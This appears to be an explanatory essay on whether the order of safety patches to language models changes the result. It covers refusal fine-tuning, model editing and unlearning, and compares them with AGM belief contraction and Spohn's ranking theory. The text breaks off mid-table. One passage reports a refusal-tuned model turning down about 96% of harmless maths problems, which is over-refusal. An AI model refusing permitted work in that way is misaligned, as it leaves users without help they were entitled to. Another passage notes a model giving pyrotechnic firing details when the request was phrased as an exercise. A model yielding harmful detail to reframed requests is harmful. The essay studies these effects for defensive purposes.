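# Does the order in which forbidden behaviours are patched out of a language model matter?

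## What would it mean for patch order to matter?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model reproduces its training text well. When a developer finds the model doing something it shouldn't, they have to change the trained model, because no engineer wrote its rules by hand and there is no faulty line of code to delete. Developers usually make these changes one complaint at a time. A *patch* is any single change to a trained model meant to stop one unwanted behaviour or remove one piece of knowledge.

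Suppose a company runs a health chatbot. On Monday its engineers patch it to stop giving drug doses, and on Thursday they patch it to stop posing as a doctor. The reverse order might have produced a different chatbot, because both patches may alter the same weights, and the engineers fit the doctor patch to a model that the dose patch has already altered. For example, Thursday's training examples might show the bot explaining that it isn't a doctor and then answering the medical question anyway, including the dose. Training on them would undo some of Monday's patch. If the dose patch came last, the doctor patch couldn't undo it in this way, though some other harm might occur.

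### The kinds of patch

Developers usually patch a behaviour with refusal fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gives a trained model a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal patch in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and a number between 0 and 1 controls how much weight the refusals get relative to the helpful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, yet the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. But what the model learns can be shallow. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's o3 model gave full electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance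 when the request read like an exercise, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. OpenAI also fine-tuned the later GPT-5, this time to make its answers safe and as helpful as safety allows.

*Model editing* changes the weights directly, so that particular inputs get a new answer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard picture, in which some layers behave like a lookup table. The activations (the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt) at the words "United States" act as a key, and a weight matrix turns that key into a value that makes the model more likely to name a president. The editor works out which value would produce the wanted answer, then solves for a change to the matrix that sends the key to the new value while changing the values for a set of old keys as little as possible. That last step has an exact formula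 and needs no training run. Researchers mostly edit facts, but the engineers could use the same method to change the chatbot's answer about one drug's maximum dose to "ask a pharmacist".

*Unlearning* has a more ambitious goal: the changed model should behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The data whose influence should go form the *forget set*, and the data whose influence should stay form the *retain set*. The crudest technique is gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes the training text more probable, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, and if it runs for long enough it wrecks the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler version, NPO, which borrows from methods that train a model on people's preferences between two answers. Each forget example counts as a rejected answer with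 no preferred partner. The formula that Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, give for the quantity to minimise simplifies, for each question and its answer, to

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the probability the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began, and $\beta$ is a chosen constant. Differentiating the formula shows that the push starts out equal to that of gradient ascent and weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets about 18% of the original push. A variant, SimNPO, leaves out the division and uses the present probability alone. The division is relevant to patch order because a later patch starts from a different model than an earlier one did, so its $r$ is measured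 against a different baseline.

Another method removes a direction from the model's activations. The activations at each layer form a vector, and many traits seem to correspond to directions in that space. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes finding a trait's direction by taking the average activations when the model shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. The engineers could find a "posing as a doctor" direction $v$ this way, scale it to length 1, and replace each activation $x$ with $x-(x\cdot v)v$, which has no component along $v$. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses this projection to remove concepts from sentence representations. Developers can also build the subtraction into the weights permanently, as *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does with a set of directions to erase knowledge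 of a concept.

Finally, a developer can leave the weights alone and store the rules outside the model. In *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a language model writes short refusal rules from each forget set, and the system looks up the relevant rules whenever a question arrives. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stored list of corrections, written as plain sentences, which the model consults before answering. Because the rules are kept as a list, adding them in a different order leaves the same rules stored.

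These methods don't all achieve the same thing. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking an output can leave the underlying influence recoverable, and that replacing one association with another is evidence of removal only if someone tests for what remains of the old one. If the chatbot merely refuses to state a dose, a later patch could make it state the dose again.

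### Four properties of a sequence

Let $w$ be the state of the model before patching, and let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the dose patch and the doctor patch. Each patch is an operator that takes one state and returns another. The company's chatbot is then $U_B(U_A(w))$. Applying the patches in the opposite order would have produced $U_A(U_B(w))$.

In the published definitions, each update depends on the state left by earlier ones. Liu and colleagues define sequential editing as a rule $W_{i+1}=f(W_i,k_{i+1},v_{i+1})$, where the next weight matrix depends on the current matrix and the next key and value. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines an unlearning algorithm that produces the model $\theta^t$ from the previous model $\theta^{t-1}$, the training data that remained at that point, and the example to be deleted. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (Wang, Zhao and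 colleagues, 2026) lets the state include anything the patching method carries from one request to the next, and treats the choice among all possible orders as an optimisation problem.

With this notation the Monday-and-Thursday question splits into four.

- *Success*: the new patch stops the behaviour it was for.
- *Preservation*: an earlier patch still works after later ones. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, write this into their goals for an editor: after round $t$ the model must give the wanted answer for every edit from round 1 onwards.
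- *Commutativity*, or order-independence: $U_B(U_A(w))=U_A(U_B(w))$. Logicians ask much the same about a person who gives up or takes on beliefs one after another.
- *Batch equivalence*: patching one at a time gives the same model as making all the patches at once. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) sets up the relevant comparison by having models unlearn four topics, among them the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials, either in sequence or jointly.

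The familiar failure is that a new patch works but undoes an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts an edit about the latest Olympics and then forgets it after an edit about what cats eat.

The other separations are easier to see in a toy model. Suppose the chatbot consists of three numbers: a guard against giving doses, a guard against posing as a doctor, and the damage to its first-aid advice. All three start at 0, and a guard works if it is 2 or more. The dose patch adds 3 to the dose guard and also adds the doctor guard's current value to the damage. The doctor patch only adds 3 to the doctor guard. Applying the dose patch first gives (3, 3, 0), while applying the doctor patch first gives (3, 3, 3). Both patches survive in either order, so a test of the two forbidden behaviours would find no difference, but only the first chatbot still gives good first-aid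 advice. *Collateral damage* is harm to knowledge or behaviour that a patch was not aimed at.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) deleted the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from a small model, in both orders. Neither deletion concerned the Colosseum, but the model could still locate it fairly well after one order and hardly at all after the other.

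In a second version of the toy, the dose patch adds 3 to the dose guard and does nothing else, while the doctor patch adds 3 to its own guard and takes 2 off the dose guard. Both orders end at (1, 3, 0), so the patches commute, but the dose guard is broken either way. Someone who compared only the two finished chatbots would report that order is harmless. Batch equivalence fails here too, because an engineer solving for both guards at once would have seen the clash and added more to the dose guard.

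Batch equivalence is a stronger requirement than agreement between orders. If every order reproduces the joint patch, which has no order, then all the orders must agree with one another. But batch equivalence doesn't guarantee that each patch works. Editors of the kind Liu and colleagues study minimise a sum of squared errors, so if one edit requires a number to be 2 and another, with equal weight, requires it to be 0, the joint solution is 1, which satisfies neither.

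Chen and colleagues note that edits can jointly imply an answer that none of them implies alone. If one edit makes Ana the head of a firm and another moves Ana to Lisbon, the model should now place the firm's head in Lisbon, but a tester who checks each edit only on its own questions won't find out whether it does. Testing unlearning also requires a reference model to compare the result with. The usual reference is a model retrained without the forget set, and Xu and colleagues define unlearning as exact when it yields the same distribution of weights as retraining. But as *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) observes, a model that has been through several rounds is the product of a history of learning and unlearning, so someone has to choose the reference before certifying anything.

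### What counts as the same model

Commutativity requires the two patch orders to produce equal models, but "equal" still has to be defined. The strictest definition compares weights. This can be too strict, because the weights of a large network can move in many directions with almost no effect on its predictions. A looser definition compares the answers the two models give today. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave the choice open by including in their formulas a comparison map that can return weights, outputs or internal representations.

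Present behaviour can be too loose a test, though, because two models that behave identically now may respond differently to the next patch. For example, if a model outputs the sum of two weights, a copy with weights 1 and 3 and a copy with weights 2 and 2 both output 4. If a patch then sets the first weight to zero, the first copy outputs 3 and the second outputs 2. Yu and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama models that had trained on the same four datasets in different orders. Some gave nearly identical predictions on the relevant prompts, then diverged after the researchers applied the same unlearning procedure to each. This is *path dependence*, where present or future behaviour depends on the sequence of changes that produced the model.

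Patch order could affect a model's weights, its present behaviour, or its response to the next patch. If two orders produce identical weights, the resulting models will behave the same way now and after the next patch, provided that any stored state and random choices match too. Identical answers on a test are only weak evidence that two models will respond the same way to the next patch, so a company that only tests its chatbot after each change could miss this kind of order effect.

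### The measures

Many of the experiments report *log-likelihood*, which is calculated from the probability $p$ that the model gives to each token of the correct answer. The negative log-likelihood of a token is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. Zero nats means a probability of 100%, 0.69 nats means 50%, and each additional nat divides the probability by about 2.7. In Schessl's experiment, the Colosseum answer had a negative log-likelihood of 0.85 nats per token in one order and 6.50 in the other, which correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about 43% and 0.15%.

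*Forget and retain scores* measure how much of the target a model has lost and how much of the rest it has kept. There is no agreed formula. Some researchers use accuracy on the forget and retain sets, where a lower forget score is better. Yu and colleagues use the fall in the log probability of the unwanted text, where a higher score is better. One of their scores for retained knowledge is 1 minus the absolute change in log-likelihood on answers the model should keep, so an improvement lowers the score just as a loss does.

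The usual measure for refusals is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that get past the patch. Xue and colleagues compute it by searching responses for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method is easy to run but a little crude, since a model so damaged that it produces gibberish would count as having complied. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines the companion measure, the *over-refusal rate*, as the share of safe prompts that a model wrongly refuses in full or in part.

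Attack success and refusals of harmless requests should be read together, because a patch can look excellent on the first measure and do badly on the second. In one of the experiments by Xue and colleagues, refusal fine-tuning cut attack success on three benchmarks from 80–86% to under 2%, but the model also went from refusing none of a set of school maths problems to refusing about 96% of them.

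### Order effects and chance

Suppose the engineers build both chatbots and find an attack success rate of 4% in one order and 7% in the other. The difference may be due to chance instead of order. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as how the computer shuffles the examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. Repeating the Monday–Thursday sequence with a new seed might also change the rate by three points. The engineers would need to run each order with several seeds and check whether the difference between orders is larger than the variation among runs of the same order.

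They also need more than one starting model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 seeds and ran unlearning ten times on each. If $I$ is the number of trained models and $J$ the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

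Repeating unlearning on a single trained model cannot remove the $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ term, which was the larger of the two variance terms for most of the methods they tried. One deterministic method gave exactly the same result every time on a given model, but its accuracy on the forget set varied across trained models with a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. They found the same problem in language models, where training fresh copies is practical. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of a small Llama model on a standard unlearning dataset took them about ten minutes.

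Schessl's Colosseum result comes from a procedure with no random sampling, so anyone who reruns it gets the same numbers, but that doesn't show how large the gap would be in another training run of the same model. By contrast, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) repeats one comparison over three training seeds and reports a gain about thirty times the seed-to-seed standard deviation. Three seeds is few, but a gain that large is hard to attribute to chance.

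Swapping two patches can also change which random numbers each one gets, because the patch that runs first uses the first numbers. Wang and colleagues avoid this by tying each random draw to its deletion request, so a request keeps the same shuffles wherever it falls in the sequence.

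## Does order matter when beliefs are removed one after another?

Logicians studied a simpler version of the patching problem long before language models were patched. They asked which beliefs a rational agent would keep if it had to give some up. The best-known answer is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 and which is named after their initials. It distinguishes *contraction*, giving up a belief without adopting its opposite, from *revision*, accepting a new belief and giving up whatever conflicts with it. A patch that only removes a behaviour is closer to contraction.

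The agent's *belief set* $K$ contains everything it believes and everything that follows logically from those beliefs. No real person believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading $K$ as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has drawn the conclusions (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

Write $K\div A$ for the belief set after the agent gives up $A$, $\mathrm{Cn}(X)$ for the logical consequences of $X$, and $K+A$ for the result of simply adding $A$ to $K$ and drawing the consequences. The AGM theory has eight postulates for contraction:

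| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K\div A=\mathrm{Cn}(K\div A)$ | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If $A\notin\mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $A\notin K\div A$ | The belief goes, unless it is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | $K\div A\subseteq K$ | Nothing new comes in. |
| Vacuity | If $A\notin K$, then $K\div A=K$ | Giving up what one doesn't believe changes nothing. |
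| Extensionality | If $A\leftrightarrow B\in\mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K\div A=K\div B$ | Wording doesn't matter, only logical content. |
| Recovery | $K\subseteq(K\div A)+A$ | Putting the belief back restores everything lost with it. |
| Conjunctive overlap | $(K\div A)\cap(K\div B)\subseteq K\div(A\wedge B)$ | A belief that survives giving up $A$, and survives giving up $B$, survives giving up "$A$ and $B$". |
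| Conjunctive inclusion | If $A\notin K\div(A\wedge B)$, then $K\div(A\wedge B)\subseteq K\div A$ | If giving up "$A$ and $B$" costs the agent $A$, whatever it keeps would also have survived giving up $A$ alone. |

### Removed beliefs stay removed

Two of these postulates are enough to prove preservation. Suppose the agent gives up $A$ and then $B$. By Success, $A$ is not in $K\div A$. By Inclusion, $(K\div A)\div B$ is a subset of $K\div A$, so $A$ is not in the final set either. The same argument covers any number of further removals, however closely $A$ and $B$ are related and however the agent chooses what else to give up. In language models, a later patch can bring back what an earlier one suppressed. This can't happen to an agent that obeys Inclusion, but a neural network may not obey it.

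Critics object to the Success postulate because some people have beliefs that nothing would get them to withdraw. They object to Inclusion because people usually stop believing something only when they learn something that counts against it, and the result ought to include that new information. That's a fair description of people, but an agent who takes in new information at each step loses the guarantee, since the new information might imply a belief the agent gave up earlier.

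Preservation also doesn't protect the beliefs that the agent was supposed to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme operation, full meet contraction, which keeps only those members of $K$ that already follow from "not $A$". It satisfies all eight AGM postulates. A scholar might believe that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she gives up the belief about the car in this way, she also loses the one about Shakespeare, and keeps only remnants like "if my car is in front of the house, Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*". In patching, this would count as enormous collateral damage.

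### What a removed belief leaves behind

The scholar's odd remnant comes from Recovery, the most disputed of the postulates. Recovery requires an agent that gives up $A$ and then adds it back to regain every belief $B$ it held before. That can only happen if $K\div A$ contains "if $A$ then $B$" for every such $B$.

This can give silly results. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child at all. Under Recovery, they keep the beliefs "if she had a child, she had a son" and "if she had a child, she had a daughter". When a reliable source later tells them that she had a child, they again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though their only evidence for either was the novel.

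Recovery is hard to get rid of. A milder-sounding replacement, which lets the agent lose a belief only if that belief helped to support $A$, implies Recovery for belief sets. Severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but for any two beliefs, at least one must go when the agent gives up the other, even if one is about parked cars and the other about Shakespeare. A third option is to track which beliefs the agent holds independently and which it has derived. Recovery then fails in the cases where it should, but a belief set alone no longer represents the agent. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn instead defends the postulates in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples*, and attributes the counterexamples to the complicated ways in which what people say interacts with how they change their minds.

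Success and Inclusion ensure that neither $A$ nor $B$ survives, whichever is removed first. The order can still affect the if-then remnants, and so what the agent believes afterwards about how $A$ and $B$ are connected.

### Why AGM stops after one step

The AGM postulates describe one removal from one belief set. They don't determine what the agent should do next, because a belief set doesn't contain enough information to decide that. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Logically, they believe the same things. But if both give up the belief that the party will support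 the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob believes only that she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it.

AGM handles the difference by giving each agent an *entrenchment* ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. But a contraction takes a belief set and an ordering and returns only a belief set, so the agent has no ordering to guide its second removal. One selection rule can be reused for every belief set, as the encyclopedia explains, but this adds no constraints beyond the original postulates, so it doesn't specify how one removal should affect the next.

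Each step must therefore change the whole *epistemic state*, which is the belief set together with whatever determines how the agent will change its beliefs next. Spohn has been developing one account of such states, ranking theory, since 1983.

### Ranking functions

A *ranking function* $\kappa$ gives each possibility a number for how strongly the agent disbelieves it. Rank 0 means that the agent doesn't disbelieve it at all, and higher numbers mean firmer disbelief. A proposition gets the rank of its least disbelieved possibility. If $W$ is the set of all possibilities, the rules are

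$$\kappa(W)=0,\qquad \kappa(\varnothing)=\infty,\qquad \kappa(A\cup B)=\min\{\kappa(A),\kappa(B)\}$$

The agent believes $A$ when it disbelieves the opposite, that is, when $\kappa(\neg A)>0$. If $\kappa(A)$ and $\kappa(\neg A)$ are both 0, it has no opinion.

The *conditional rank* of $B$ given $A$ is how much extra disbelief $B$ would meet if $A$ were true:

$$\kappa(B\mid A)=\kappa(A\cap B)-\kappa(A)$$

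Conditional ranks give a definition of support. $A$ is a reason for $B$ if "not $B$" is harder to believe, or $B$ is easier to believe, given $A$ than given "not $A$". Whenever $A$ is a reason for $B$ in this sense, $B$ is also a reason for $A$.

To give up $A$, subtract $\kappa(\neg A)$ from the rank of every possibility in which $A$ is false, and leave the other ranks alone. The least disbelieved way for $A$ to be false then has rank 0, so the agent no longer believes $A$. If the agent didn't believe $A$ to begin with, $\kappa(\neg A)$ is already 0 and nothing changes. A single removal of this kind satisfies all the AGM postulates, and the result is another ranking function, so the agent can go straight on to the next removal. (Revision is less tidy, because someone also has to specify how firmly the agent holds the new belief.)

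### An example with four possibilities

Suppose a visitor believes that a museum is open today ($A$) and that its café is open ($B$). The café has its own street door and sometimes opens when the museum is shut. On museum days, though, it is almost always open. These are the visitor's ranks at the start and after giving up one belief:

| Possibility | Start | After giving up "the museum is open" | After giving up "the café is open" |
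|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Museum only | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Café only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the museum belief is removed first, the two possibilities with a closed museum drop by 1. The visitor no longer rules out that both places are closed, so the café belief has gone too, and the instruction to give it up changes nothing. The only possibility still ruled out is an open museum with a closed café, so the visitor ends up believing "if the museum is open, so is the café".

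If the café belief is removed first, the two possibilities with a closed café drop by 1. "Both closed" was the more plausible of the two, so it reaches 0, and the visitor also stops believing that the museum is open. The second removal again changes nothing. But this time the visitor still rules out both "museum only" and "café only", and so believes that the museum is open if and only if the café is.

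After either order, the visitor no longer believes that the museum is open or that the café is, so a test of those two beliefs would show no difference. But suppose the visitor then walks past and sees people drinking coffee inside. They will go back to believing that the museum is open if they gave up the café belief first, but not if they gave up the museum belief first.

This example doesn't depend on accepting ranking theory. The second removal changes nothing in either order, so the result follows from one ordinary AGM contraction and the Vacuity postulate. An agent can obey every AGM postulate at each step and still end up with different beliefs depending on the order of the removals.

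### Spohn's theorem

Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, states exactly when this happens, a result he had already given in 1999. Removing $A$ and then $B$ leaves a different belief set from removing $B$ and then $A$ if and only if

1. the agent believes both $A$ and $B$ at the start,
2. $\kappa(B\mid\neg A)=0$ or $\kappa(A\mid\neg B)=0$, and
3. $\kappa(\neg B\mid\neg A)<\kappa(\neg B\mid A)$.

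Order can matter only if the agent believes both $A$ and $B$. If it doesn't believe $A$, then removing $A$ first does nothing. Removing $A$ after $B$ also does nothing, because by Inclusion removing $B$ adds no beliefs. Both orders therefore give the same result as removing only $B$.

The last inequality in the list requires $A$ and $B$ to support each other. In the museum case, "the café is closed" has rank 2 given that the museum is open and rank 0 given that the museum is closed.

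The remaining requirement, the one with the two zeros, limits how strongly the two beliefs can support each other. It holds in the museum example because a visitor who supposed the museum was closed wouldn't rule out an open café. It fails only when supposing either belief false would make the agent positively disbelieve the other. In that case the agent still believes "$A$ if and only if $B$" after both removals, whichever belief is removed first.

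For an agent that believes both propositions, the theorem reduces to a comparison of three numbers. Let $x$ be the rank of "$A$ but not $B$", $y$ the rank of "$B$ but not $A$", and $z$ the rank of "neither". All three are above 0. Working through the subtractions gives four cases:

| Size of $z$ | What the agent still believes about $A$ and $B$ | Final ranks in the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ below both $x$ and $y$ | "$A$ if and only if $B$", in both orders | Different |
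| $\min(x,y)\le z<x+y$ | Depends on the order | Different |
| $z=x+y$ | Nothing, in both orders | Same |
| $z>x+y$ | "$A$ or $B$", in both orders | Same |

The museum has $x=2$, $y=1$ and $z=1$, so it is in the second row. In the first two rows, removing $A$ first always leaves "if $A$ then $B$", and removing $B$ first always leaves "if $B$ then $A$". Each order may also leave the other conditional. Spohn's *Ranking Functions, AGM Style* traces the failure of commutativity to the fact that one of the conditionals can survive in one order but not the other.

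The row with $z=x+y$ covers independent beliefs. Suppose the visitor also believes that their sister's train is on time, which has nothing to do with the museum. The ranks start at 0 for both beliefs being true, 1 for only one being false, and 2 for both being false. Removing the museum belief changes the ranks to 0 for "both true" and "only the train is on time", and 1 for the other two cases. Removing the train belief then makes all four ranks 0. The opposite order gives the same final ranks, so either way the visitor has no opinion about either belief and sees no connection between them.

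The order of removal also doesn't matter when two beliefs count against each other. Suppose two guards are careful never to take a break at the same time. If someone gives up the belief that the first guard is at his post, and then the belief that the second is, they will still believe that at least one guard is there, whichever belief they give up first.

Overlapping beliefs produce an order effect only if they also support each other, but not so tightly that the link between them survives intact whichever is removed first.

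### Why the size of the gaps matters

An ordering of the possibilities would have worked as well as numbers in the museum example, but it isn't always enough. For example, three agents could all have $x=2$ and $y=2$, but have $z=3$, $z=4$ and $z=5$. They put the four possibilities in the same order, so any single removal would leave them with the same beliefs. But their beliefs differ if they give up both $A$ and $B$. The agent with $z=3$ keeps "if $A$ then $B$" in one order of removal and "if $B$ then $A$" in the other. The agent with $z=4$ keeps nothing in either order, and the agent with $z=5$ keeps "$A$ or $B$".

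Few people could say whether they disbelieve something to degree 3 or 4, but these degrees, called ranks, can be inferred from how an agent's beliefs change under repeated removals. In *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Hild and Spohn (2008) show that, given a rich enough stock of propositions, the beliefs an agent would have after every possible sequence of removals determine its ranks up to multiplication by a constant, much as lengths are fixed up to the choice of inches or centimetres. Matthias Hild had the idea first, in an unpublished 1997 manuscript, and Spohn reached it independently.

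The same work gives a complete set of laws for repeated contraction, two of which concern order. Under the first, the order of removal never matters when two beliefs can't both be false. For example, a detective who is sure that there was one killer may believe that it wasn't the butler and that it wasn't the cook. Removing these beliefs in either order leaves the detective with the same beliefs and has the same effect on later removals. Under the second law, which Spohn calls path independence, the detective can reach the same state by first giving up "it was neither the butler nor the cook", which makes the less firmly excluded suspect a possibility, and then giving up the exclusion of the other suspect if it is still in place.

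Not everyone accepts ranks as the right description of an epistemic state. Booth and Chandler (2016), in *Extending the Harper Identity to Iterated Belief Change*, use only an ordering of possibilities from more to less plausible, and they note that repeated contraction has been studied far less than repeated revision. Hansson (2010), in *Multiple and iterated contraction reduced to single-step single-sentence contraction*, uses a quite different construction, which reduces a series of removals to one removal of a single sentence, and finds that the outcome still unavoidably depends on order.

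### Same beliefs, different state

Spohn's theorem compares belief sets. Two agents can have the same belief set but different ranks, as happens when $z$ is below both $x$ and $y$.

Suppose someone believes that two lamps in the next room are on and that they share a circuit. They assign rank 2 to only one lamp being on, whichever it is, and rank 1 to both being off. If they give up the belief that the left lamp is on and the belief that the right lamp is on, in either order, they end up believing that the lamps are both on or both off. But the final ranks depend on the order. If they give up the belief about the left lamp first, "only the left is on" has rank 2 and "only the right is on" has rank 1. If they start with the right lamp, the ranks are swapped.

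Their beliefs at this point do not show the difference. Now they learn that the lamps may be on separate circuits, and give up "both or neither". This lowers both mixed possibilities by 1. The person who began with the left lamp ends up believing "if the left lamp is on, so is the right", and the person who began with the right lamp believes the converse. This is path dependence in a system with four possibilities and no randomness. It is the logical counterpart of what Yu and colleagues saw in their Llama models.

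### Removing beliefs together

If the order of removal causes problems, the agent could try to give up all the beliefs at once. Logicians distinguish *choice contraction*, in which the agent must give up at least one belief on a list, from *package contraction* (also called parallel contraction), in which it must give up all of them. A developer who wants to remove several forbidden behaviours needs package contraction.

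*Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) gives an example in which order matters. Someone believes that Alfred and Barry are both guilty, and would suspend judgement entirely if they gave up the belief that both are. In ranking terms, they disbelieve every alternative to joint guilt equally. If they give up the belief in Barry's guilt and then the belief in Alfred's, they keep "if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred". In the reverse order, they keep "if Alfred is guilty, so is Barry". The evidence against the two men is the same, so the surviving belief depends only on which name came up first. Hansson makes the general point that a sequence can't treat two inputs equally, so it is often better to make the changes together.

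It is less obvious how to do that. Removing the single belief "$A$ or $B$" would also remove $A$ and $B$, but this is too drastic, since an agent can doubt each claim and still think that at least one is true. Removing "$A$ and $B$" is too weak, because the agent may then keep one of them. Chandler and Booth cite a proof by André Fuhrmann that no other sentence built from the two with "and", "or" and "not" works in general either.

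Spohn (2010), in *Multiple contraction revisited*, proposes a simple alternative. Work out what the agent would believe after giving up $A_1$ alone, then what it would believe after giving up $A_2$ alone, and so on, always starting from the original state. The agent keeps only the beliefs that appear in every one of these results:

$$K\div\{A_1,\dots,A_n\}=(K\div A_1)\cap\dots\cap(K\div A_n)$$

The order of the list can't matter, because the results have the same intersection in any order. For Alfred and Barry, each single removal keeps a different one of the two conditionals, so the intersection contains neither.

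Fuhrmann and Hansson rejected this definition because it implies that adding a belief to the list can never leave the agent with more beliefs, a principle their own preferred construction violates. Spohn replied, and Chandler and Booth agree, that this objection carries little weight without an independent reason to want weaker principles. Chandler and Booth also prove that the definition carries natural versions of all eight AGM postulates over from single removals to packages, which matters more than the conflict with one rival construction.

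Package contraction can differ from one-at-a-time removal even when order makes no difference. In the museum and train example, giving up either belief alone leaves the other. Both results contain "the museum is open or the train is on time", so a visitor who gives up the two beliefs together keeps it. A visitor who gives them up one after another loses it in either order, so the removals commute but batch equivalence fails.

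Spohn's formula determines what the agent believes after one package of beliefs is removed, but removing a second package requires a full epistemic state. Chandler and Booth construct one by merging the orderings that each single removal would produce, which rank the possibilities from most to least plausible. Their preferred method takes the most plausible possibilities from every ordering, places them together at the front of a new one, deletes them from the old ones, and repeats for the next rank until none are left. They call it TeamQueue, after couples in a supermarket who join different queues and check out together as soon as one partner reaches a till. For the museum and the train, the merged ordering has three possibilities tied at the front and "museum closed, train late" at the back. Chandler and Booth note that the method would need adapting for richer states, such as ranking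 functions, because it uses only orderings.

All of this assumes that the agent can still consult its original state. If it has already given up $A$ when the request to give up $B$ arrives, it needs some record of what it believed before the first removal to match the result of a package contraction. The museum visitor has ranks $x=2$, $y=1$, $z=1$. Suppose a second visitor has ranks of 2 for all three. After giving up the museum belief, both have a rank of 2 for "museum only" and 0 for everything else, so their epistemic states are identical. But if they had given up both beliefs together, the first would have kept "if the museum is open, so is the café", and the second would have kept nothing. No rule that takes only the current state as its input can therefore give the right result for both visitors.

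## Does order matter when corrections are added one after another?

A refusal patch gives the chatbot a new rule, such as "refuse to give doses", that conflicts with its earlier behaviour. In belief-change terms, this is a revision rather than a contraction, which would only remove something. Earlier patches are therefore less safe, because a new correction may displace an old one.

We can see when this happens by treating the health chatbot as an ideal reasoner with beliefs about which requests it should refuse. $A$ stands for "refuse to give doses" and $B$ for "refuse to pose as a doctor". There are four possible policies: neither, $A$ only, $B$ only, or both. Before any patch, the chatbot believes that it should do neither.

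### One correction at a time

Write $K*A$ for the belief set after the agent accepts $A$. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern list the eight AGM postulates for revision. Six of them require that $K*A$ be a belief set, contain $A$ (the Success postulate for revision), contain nothing beyond what follows from $K$ and $A$ together, contain all of that if $A$ is consistent with $K$, be consistent unless $A$ is a contradiction, and not depend on how $A$ is worded. The other two concern conjunctions and require that, if $B$ is consistent with $K*A$, revising by "$A$ and $B$" gives the same result as revising by $A$ and then simply adding $B$.

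All eight hold exactly when the agent acts as if it ranked the possibilities from most to least plausible. After accepting $A$, it believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible possibilities where $A$ holds.

These single-step rules already determine the outcome of some sequences. If $B$ is consistent with $K*A$, then accepting $A$ and then $B$ gives $K*(A\wedge B)$. If $A$ is also consistent with $K*B$, the reverse order gives the same result. So when neither correction alone would make the agent reject the other, both orders produce the same beliefs as a joint correction.

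But patches often fail this condition, because a patch for one fault usually leaves other faults in place. If the chatbot gets only the doctor patch, its belief set $K*B$ still contains "not $A$", the belief that it should give doses. The AGM postulates therefore don't determine what happens to $A$ if the dose patch came first.

### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that AGM does too little to preserve conditional beliefs, which are beliefs about what the agent would believe if it learned something else. They added four postulates. In the table, $\Psi$ is an epistemic state, $\mathrm{Bel}(\Psi)$ is its belief set, and $\Psi*A*B$ is the state after accepting $A$ and then $B$.

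| | In symbols | In words | What accepting $A$ does to the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
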